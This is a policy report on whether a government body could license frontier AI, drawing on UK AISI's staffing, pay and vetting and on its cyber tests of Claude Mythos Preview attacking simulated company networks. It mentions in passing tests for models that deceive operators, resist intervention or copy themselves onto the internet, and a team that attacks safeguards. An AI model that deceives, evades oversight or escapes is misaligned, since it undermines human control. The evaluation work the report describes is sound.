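# Whether a government agency could build the expertise to evaluate frontier AI models

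## What an agency would need to know to license an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under a licensing system, a company could not train or release one without a government agency's approval, much as a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency would have to judge how dangerous a model is, usually before the public had used it. That takes scarce technical skill, and many of the people who have it work for the companies that would be applying for licences. Several governments have begun to build their own expertise. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department (CAISI), and the European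 Union has its AI Office. Whether a government body could do the job well is a separate question from whether licensing is desirable.

### The 2023 proposal and its successors

At a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first proposed a federal body that would license AI projects above some level of capability, with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). He then asked for safety standards in the form of specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Kennedy asked whether he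 would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

The other witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted a review like the FDA's, in which scientifically qualified outsiders examine a developer's "safety case". The law firm Pillsbury summarised this as requiring the developer to prove that the benefits outweigh the harms. Marcus also wanted an agency that would monitor models after release and could recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary published in Understanding AI the same week, concluded that Altman's plan was not ready.

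Congress did not create the agency, but the idea has come back. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models as effectively licensing. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (The Business Times) reports that Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the federal government block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a bill that goes much further, the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI.

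### Which models need a licence

Any such law has to say which models it covers, and this already takes expertise. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set is the amount of computing power that goes into a model. A developer can report that figure, and an official with no knowledge of machine learning can check it against a number in a statute. Altman thought the number would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as helping someone create a novel biological agent or manipulating people's beliefs, but admitted that this was harder. The agency would have to test a model to learn whether it crossed a capability threshold, so it would need competent testers before it had any applications to decide.

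There is still no settled definition of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) devotes an appendix to definitions of frontier AI and to the thresholds that might trigger an audit. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed what counts as a frontier model among the open questions about the US framework, and in October Conner still could not tell which models it covered. The Ban Superintelligence Act would leave the definition to the head of the new department, who could adjust it as the technology advanced. This would avoid writing a threshold into the statute that could go out of date, but the department's staff would have to follow the field closely enough to set a good one.

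### Tests, and why a poor tester underestimates a model

Once a model falls under the law, the agency needs evidence about it, most of which comes from structured tests called evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Behavioural evaluations examine what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its operators or resists their attempts to intervene. Safeguard evaluations measure how well the developer's protections, chiefly the model's trained refusals and the filters on its output, withstand attacks.

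The methods differ a lot in cost. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) put sets of standard questions at the cheap end, followed by attempts to provoke harmful output through a model's ordinary interface, and then attacks that use extensive added tools or examine the model's inner workings. They also list studies of a model's effects on people, including "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

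The hard part of any capability test is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. It has 50 small programs with one flaw in each, and it requires stronger safeguards before release for any model that finds 25 or more. One tester pastes each program into a chat window, asks once, and gets 6 right answers, or 12 per cent, so the model passes easily.

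A second tester gives the same model ten tries at each program. If every try had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent, and the model would find around 36 of the flaws. Real tries are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same programs, so the gain from repetition alone would be smaller. The second tester can also let the model run the code and see what happens, put worked examples in the prompt, or train it further on similar problems. A determined attacker would do all this too, and because he can check whether a flaw is real, he could easily discard nine wrong answers.

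The model might also refuse all 50 tasks. A score of zero would then reflect its safeguards rather than its ability. To measure its ability, the tester needs a version that wasn't trained to refuse, and for most leading models only the developer can supply one.

Errors of this kind usually underestimate a model's ability, because the model may be able to do more than a weak tester gets it to do. (The main exception is a model that saw the test questions during training and scores above its real ability, which is one reason to keep tests secret.) The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out AISI's purpose, called the problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it a research topic for the new institute.

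This matters more for licensing than for research. A test that finds a dangerous ability gives the agency a reason to refuse a licence, but an agency that grants one will usually be relying on tests that found little, and those results are only as reliable as the testers are skilled. The UK government warned that evaluations may not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or assure anyone that safeguards work. It also said that AISI would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions, a responsibility that a licensing agency would have to take on.

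### Three levels of competence

An agency could run its own tests, judge tests run by the developer, or supervise private auditors who do the testing. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, and divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work themselves when the possible harm was severe, the risks were poorly understood, companies' claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive.

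An agency that runs its own tests needs the most staff, computing power, model access and security. It needs machine-learning engineers and specialists in each danger, such as biologists and hackers. Stein and colleagues assume up to a dozen people for a single threat. It also needs enough computing power to run a model many times on long tasks. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that a government with substantial public computing can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on foreign cloud providers faces different constraints. The agency needs access beyond the ordinary user's interface ("black-box" access), to some or all of the model's internals ("grey-box" and "white-box" access). Testers may need security clearances, because a good test of whether a model can help to build a weapon contains knowledge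 about building weapons, and its results show where the model is most useful to a criminal.

Judging a developer's tests takes fewer people and far less computing power, perhaps only enough to repeat a sample of the results, but the people must be skilled. An official reading the first tester's report on the 50 programs would see a score of 12 per cent, well below the line, and would have to know to ask how many tries the model had, what tools it used, and whether it had refused any tasks. Stein and colleagues expect such an official to work mainly from reports, with further access to the model if needed. Without that access, the agency could criticise the developer's methods but not check its results. The UK government wrote in 2023 that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies and that outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results.

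Supervising auditors looks cheapest. The agency accredits private testers, sets their standards, polices conflicts of interest and punishes bad work, so it can employ more generalists. It needs little computing power and can ask for access to a model only when something looks wrong. But it must see the auditors' own files and make sure they keep secrets as well as an official would. It also still has to make some judgements about models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and the department would then take the evidence to a federal judge. Someone in the department would have to understand that evidence well enough to defend it in court against the developer's own scientists.

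There are only rough guides to how large such an agency should be. Stein and colleagues counted the public staff who work on audits in seven US regimes and scaled the counts to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for 2024. They list the regimes roughly from the most critical audits to the least.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share | Access to company information |
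|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | On suspicion |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | On suspicion |

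Stein and colleagues conclude from this that a US agency closely involved in auditing would need hundreds of staff. That estimate is uncertain, because the three most critical regimes alone give figures from 100 to 2,000, and the researchers warn that the size of an industry does not necessarily track the demand for audits. They describe how existing regimes divide the work but do not measure whether the regimes succeed. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the sensitive tests that need access to a model's internals, and say that private auditors under public oversight could handle audits of company governance, most security checks and standard question sets.

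Stein and colleagues also raise a problem with starting at the cheapest level. They write that public bodies in aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity learned through years of access to companies' information, and that this experience later let them write standard guidelines and hand some of the auditing to private firms. So they advise AI institutes to build expertise by doing audits. If they are right, an agency that had never run a test would struggle to judge one or to notice that an auditor had done it poorly.

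### Two expectations and five questions

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing and favoured regulation, put the sceptical view bluntly. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". He added that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures. His warning was about underfunded agencies. A stronger claim is that government will always trail industry, whatever it spends. Senator Peter Welch came close to that claim when he said it was impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology, though he took this as a reason to have an agency.

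Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, was hopeful in her foreword to the UK government's paper of November 2023. She wrote that Britain would not wait to react to AI and was building a state body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), that would move the discussion from speculation towards science. The government argued in the paper that governments must have their own technical expertise, and that only they can run tests that draw on national-security secrets. On this view, AISI shows that a state can build that expertise.

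Both expectations are too general to settle by argument, but the record of actual agencies bears on them, and five questions bring it out.

1. Can the body hire? It competes for specialists with the companies it examines, and it has to keep them after they have become more valuable.
2. Does it get access? A developer may offer a model voluntarily, on its own terms and timetable, or a law may compel it to. What matters for elicitation is which version of the model arrives and what the testers may do with it.
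3. Does it have methods of its own? A body that only repeats the developer's tests will miss whatever the developer missed.
4. Is it fast enough? OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. A government body has to finish while its answer can still affect the release, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that rulemaking and procurement often move more slowly than the technology.
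5. Does anyone have to act on its findings? AISI's founding paper left release decisions to others, whereas Altman's agency could have withdrawn a licence. An accurate report that a developer may ignore is of limited use to a licensing system, and an agency with power over a release but poor evidence could do harm in both directions.

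## Hiring AI researchers into the British civil service

In 2023 the British government began hiring AI specialists for a taskforce that has since grown into AISI. AISI has been recruiting for three years, has lost several senior staff, and publishes its salaries. Its record is the best available evidence on whether a government can hire and keep people whom AI developers also want.

### From a taskforce to 100 specialists

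The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce. Nate Burnikell, who now helps to run AISI, was head of safety in what his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, calls the Foundation Model Taskforce. By September 2023 it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, appeared under that title before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2023, *Corrected oral evidence*). The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

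Funding has also grown. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, reports that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year. The AI Security Institute's own *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* gives the same annual figure. At that rate, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report of May 2026, puts the government's total backing at £360 million.

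On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, techUK, the money is part of an AI security package of more than £415 million that also includes a new biosecurity initiative and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. Neither source gives the period over which AISI will receive the money. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the annual budget by £40 million, or about 60 per cent, and over five years by £24 million, or 36 per cent.

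Staff numbers are harder to follow from year to year. In an undated text that still appeared under its blog posts in 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had recruited over 30 technical staff. Research Professional News reported that in May 2024 a Commons committee praised the team as "impressive and growing" and asked the next government to keep empowering it to recruit. By June 2026 AISI claimed more than 100 technical staff, but a month earlier The New York Times had counted roughly 100 employees of all kinds. The two counts can't both be right, since AISI also employs policy, operations and strategy teams. AISI's count is presumably more accurate, since it knows its own payroll better.

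A hundred specialists is a lot for a body that started from nothing in 2023, but Stein and colleagues thought a closely involved American agency would need hundreds of staff. They put the need at up to a dozen people for a single threat. At a dozen each, 100 people could cover about eight threats if they did nothing else, but AISI's researchers also study how to make models safer.

### Its recruits and its leaders

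AISI hired some of its most senior people from AI developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Others came from the intelligence agencies and academia, and the New York Times described a mix that included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

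Career officials handled the government side. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister and had worked on the Cabinet Office's COVID taskforce, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. This division of labour probably helped, because neither a researcher from DeepMind nor an official from Downing Street would know both which researchers to hire and how to get an unusual pay case past another department.

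The first prominent departure was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who left the civil service in August 2024. He had been a founding member of AISI, a leading figure behind the Bletchley summit and a government policy adviser for two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). A year later the government promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that housed AISI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that autumn. Leung had meanwhile also become the prime minister's AI adviser, so she could no longer give AISI her full attention.

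AISI lost more of its leaders in 2026. Irving announced that he was leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. In August Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete became director with Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

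In June 2026 AISI's listed leaders were an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director. By November at least three of the four had left those posts. That is heavy turnover for a few months, though none of the three left for a developer and one had been an interim appointment. Among the new leaders, De Zoete had played a key part in setting up AISI, and Burnikell had been there since the taskforce and had led its technical research and evaluation teams. The scientific post looks harder to fill than the administrative ones. Irving used his farewell essay to ask experienced research directors to take over his job.

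### How AISI pays a researcher

Civil service salaries are too low to attract many AI researchers, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) pays specialists a salary made up of two parts. Its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for researchers who can work on controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour, describes both parts.

AISI pays each recruit a base salary that an ordinary official might earn, plus a "technical allowance" that comes with it and can be spent on anything. Together they make up the advertised salary, which for most offers falls between £65,000 and £145,000. The government also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into the recruit's pension. AISI keeps the job outside the digital, data and technology pay framework, which government departments normally use for software engineers and other technical officials. It says this is because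 the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI safety and in the architecture of advanced models.

A researcher at the top of the pay range for Level 5, the middle of AISI's five advertised levels, earns £115,000. This consists of a £61,620 base and a £53,380 allowance, which is 46 per cent of the salary. The government's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base alone, or £17,851, which brings the whole package to £132,851. The same percentage of the full salary would be £33,316, so splitting the salary reduces contributions to the researcher's pension by £15,465 a year.

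The advert gives the base salaries and allowances for every level, and the pension contributions and totals follow from them.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Advertised salary | Pension contribution | Total package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 | £76,545–£86,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 | £98,719–£108,719 |
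| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 | £122,851–£132,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 | £146,613–£156,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

The totals are only a rough guide to what the package is worth. The civil service runs a defined-benefit scheme, which promises a set pension in retirement, so the researcher does not own the employer's contribution. A 28-year-old who plans to stay for two years may value that contribution at much less than £17,851.

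Across the five levels, the allowance makes up between 39 and 50 per cent of the advertised salary. A Level 3 researcher has a base salary of £39,850, which is less than the £44,620 that AISI offered for a non-technical job in the middle ranks of the civil service, but the allowance raises the total to at least £65,000. The base salary stops rising near the top, so someone who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 gets £10,000 more in allowance but no increase in pension.

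That non-technical job was about pay. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, sought someone to work on technical allowances and retention, which it described as top priorities for AISI's director and chief technical officer. The recruit would also gather evidence on what the market pays and help develop "non-standard reward approaches". So AISI's leaders did not think the allowance had solved the problem.

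### What the developers can add

AI developers compete hard with one another for researchers, offering large salaries and shares in the company. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*, which summarises a Fortune article of August 2026, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as drawing researchers away from Google DeepMind with such offers.

How much a recruit gives up by joining AISI depends on the offer he turns down. Any developer that pays more than £166,613 in salary beats AISI's highest advertised package, even if it contributes nothing to a pension. Suppose a developer offers the Level 5 researcher £200,000 (an illustrative figure, not an advertised rate). He would give up £85,000 a year, or 43 per cent of that offer, by taking AISI's £115,000. If the offer were £300,000, he would give up £185,000 a year, or 62 per cent, which comes to £555,000 over three years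 before tax. Counting AISI's pension contribution narrows the larger gap to about £167,000 a year. Shares in the developer, for which AISI offers no equivalent, would widen the gap again. Nobody can know in advance by how much, because their value depends on what the company is worth when the researcher can sell.

The government could afford to close this gap if it wanted to, though doing so would take a lot of money from research and computing power. Raising the pay of 100 specialists from £115,000 to £300,000 would cost £18.5 million a year, before payroll taxes. That is 28 per cent of AISI's £66 million annual budget, and three years of it would use less than half of the new £120 million.

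The harder constraint is probably pay in the rest of the civil service. A researcher on £115,000 already earns about two and a half times as much as the pay and reward lead on £44,620, and one on £300,000 would earn nearly seven times as much. Other departments also employ scarce specialists who would ask for the same treatment. When AISI advertised the pay job, it sought someone who could work with senior people across government and listed familiarity with "Civil Service pay constraints" as desirable. An agency with its own pay scale in statute could avoid some of these constraints, but its staff would still be public servants whose salaries ministers would have to defend.

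To match the market, AISI would also have to keep up with rapid changes in it. Zeki Data, whose analysis Fortune used, found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio was 22 to one. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing, and DeepMind was still gaining people overall. But if DeepMind's position can weaken this quickly even with Google's money, a modest rise in AISI's allowance will not resolve AISI's difficulty in competing for researchers.

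### Hiring without open competition

The hiring process, like pay, makes it harder for the civil service to recruit AI researchers. Departments must normally fill posts through "fair and open competition", which means advertising the job and appointing the best candidate on merit. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, says AISI came to it in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire expected to start work about a week after applying.

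Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. DSIT relied on the first ground, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the necessary AI skills could not be found elsewhere in government.

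Approving each appointment separately would have been slow, so the Commission piloted a new approach it calls "class approvals". It agreed in advance which types of role AISI could fill by exception and how AISI had to assess candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews. Within those limits, AISI could appoint a small number of people. AISI reported regularly to the Commission, which checked whether it was keeping to the conditions. The Commission later expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it does not name.

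The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests its candidates fairly hard. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists one or two skills assessments for technical applicants, such as a coding test, followed by two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. An engineer who has never worked in government would probably find this process fairly normal. Applicants for non-technical jobs also have interviews, but according to the page they need not answer in the rigid formats that civil service interviews often require.

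The exception matters for a licensing agency because it shows that a government can speed up hiring without new legislation. But the Commission describes exceptions as a way of getting specialist skills "for a fixed period", so they suit an agency that expects staff turnover better than one that wants to train examiners over a decade. The Commission publishes only the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above. Most researchers rank well below that, so outsiders can do little to check how AISI picked them. In this account of its own success, the Commission also does not report how many people AISI hired through class approvals, how long each appointment took, or how many of the recruits stayed.

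### Why some people take the pay cut

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tells applicants in another 2026 advert that its teams include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. This is good evidence that the pay gap does not stop everyone. It is much weaker evidence that the gap does no harm, because people who turned AISI down or never applied are not on its staff list.

Researchers who did join give reasons that have little to do with money. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving wrote that coordination on AI was important and lacked resources, and that people often asked about his move because they were considering a similar one. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called the job his favourite to date. He had left DeepMind expecting to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought most useful research needed a developer's access to models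 and computing power. He later changed his mind, arguing that safety teams inside the companies work within a fairly narrow range of strategies and that independent researchers can try others.

He did say that research needing very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models is easiest to do inside a developer. A researcher who wants to do that work has a reason to avoid AISI at any salary. AISI therefore competes partly on the work it offers, and advertises early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and permission to publish.

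Early access is the most distinctive of these and the least secure, because AISI depends on the developers for it. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI acknowledged in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that the government had been working to retain early access and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If such interruptions became routine, AISI would lose evidence about models and one of its best ways to attract recruits.

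AISI also has the appeal of a small, successful organisation. Irving thought friction with the rest of government had fallen over time because each useful result earned the institute more freedom to do things differently. The Commission's decision to expand its pilot is consistent with this. AISI could also lose that freedom if it had a bad year.

### Keeping people through reorganisations and short stays

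Burnham's decision to abolish DSIT worried people close to AISI. Hogarth, still AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the government, called the change "a big mistake" that would waste time. The change also had some benefit for AISI, because the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister than DSIT was.

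Beaumont and Leung left their posts within about two months of the reorganisation, but nothing in the public record ties either departure to it. Beaumont's job was interim, and the government attributed Leung's decision to personal circumstances. She stayed on part-time. A better test of Hogarth's warning will be whether less prominent engineers renew their contracts in later months.

Most of the people whose departures are publicly known have stayed close to the field. Irving was starting a non-profit to research alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he remained an adviser to AISI. Antony Declercq, who had led AISI's institutional strategy, now studies the design of AI regulation at RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, went to the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience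 against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. These few cases involve senior researchers and policy staff, so they can't establish a turnover rate or show whether AISI keeps the young engineers who build and run its tests, who are probably the people developers would most like to hire.

AISI seems to accept that many people will stay only briefly. It borrows some staff from other employers on secondment and uses consulting contracts. Britain and the United States agreed in 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, and DSIT announced an agreement that opened the way to exchanges with Australia (*UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026).

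Short stays have advantages for research. A researcher who comes from a developer for two years brings recent knowledge of how models are trained, which would soon go out of date even if they stayed longer. Licensing work needs more continuity. An examiner has to remember what a developer promised about its last model, apply the same standard to its competitors, and perhaps defend a refusal in court two years later. If most of the technical staff have left by then, the agency depends on its written records and the few people who stayed. AISI does not issue licences, so it has had few occasions to test how turnover affects this work.

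### Nationality and vetting

AISI can recruit from most of the international market for AI researchers because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical jobs follow the ordinary civil service rules, which limit them to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens and certain other groups. An American or Chinese engineer may therefore be eligible for a job designing tests, while an American policy specialist may not be eligible for the team that explains the results to ministers.

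Security vetting is the tighter restriction. Every recruit for the 2026 research jobs must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline security checks before starting, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the "security clearance" level above it usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. "Developed vetting", the level for the most sensitive work, usually requires at least ten.

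A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London could start work at AISI but would normally have to wait two years for the first of these clearances, by which time he might be about to leave. He would be unlikely to get the highest one at all. In tests that draw on national-security secrets, the people who know the secrets will therefore often not be those with the best machine-learning skills, and the two groups have to work together without sharing everything.

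AISI's mix of staff, which includes code breakers and weapons inspectors, helps with this problem. So does bringing in officials from the intelligence agencies, such as Beaumont, who came from GCHQ and later returned, because they already have both clearance and technical experience. Some AISI jobs also don't require vetting. But a licensing agency that had to judge weapons risks for every new model would need more cleared specialists than a research institute that can choose its projects, and paying higher salaries would not shorten the required period of residence.

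### Moving between AISI and the developers

AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests, and its staff may later want to work for them. Movement in both directions gives it knowledge it could hardly get otherwise. Someone who has trained models at OpenAI knows where a weak test is likely to miss something, and may know which colleague to ring when a model behaves oddly.

They also create conflicts of interest. A former employee may still own shares in a company whose value could rise or fall with AISI's findings. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it, and friendship can have the same effect unintentionally. The departures described above give little sign of a rush from AISI to the developers, as none of the senior leaders who left in 2026 took a job at one. But those leaders were the most visible people in the organisation and the most likely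 to be criticised for such a move.

AISI's wider relations with the developers add to the problem. It says publicly that it collaborates closely with them and helps them make decisions about safety. This is useful work for a research institute, but it makes it awkward for AISI to judge the same companies. The British government also has ties to developers. According to techUK, the government's new biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

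These conflicts do limited damage while AISI can only advise, since a developer gains little by influencing a report that it is free to ignore. They would matter much more if the same people could block a release worth billions of pounds. A licensing agency could require its examiners to sell their shares, bar them from assessing applications by former employers, and make them wait before joining a company they had examined. Each of these rules would shrink the pool of recruits. The waiting period would be a particular deterrent, because people who had already taken a pay cut would have to wait longer to earn more again. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous two years would have kept out Irving, who came straight from DeepMind.

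## What British government testers can find out, and what they need from developers

AISI has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and outsiders can follow this work in more detail than most of what it does. Its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 are a good guide to its competence, because a lot depended on the results and Anthropic's own statements could not settle how dangerous the model was. Anthropic considered it so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

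### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set Mythos Preview two kinds of task. One was the "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas someone attacking a real company has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

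AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

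The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have stopped after about 18 steps on average. A tester who had made only three of these ten attempts would have had a 29 per cent chance of seeing no successful attack.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also became the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The April checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck among the ordinary office systems, and AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking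 industrial ones. A less careful tester might have reported the failure as reassuring, a month before the newer checkpoint succeeded.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

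A narrow conclusion is still useful to ministers. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that had previously needed rare expertise. Three completed attacks are ample support for such a warning, but blocking or approving a release would take firmer evidence.

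### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the share of successes in ten attempts will usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/10). One common 95 per cent interval for 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval, therefore contains every value of p for which

|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

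This gives a range from about 11 to 60 per cent. The counts below are AISI's, and the intervals are calculated from them by the same method.

| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
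| Mythos Preview, May checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals overlap a lot, so the rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the nine at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. AISI had better evidence for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, since it also completed Cooling Tower.

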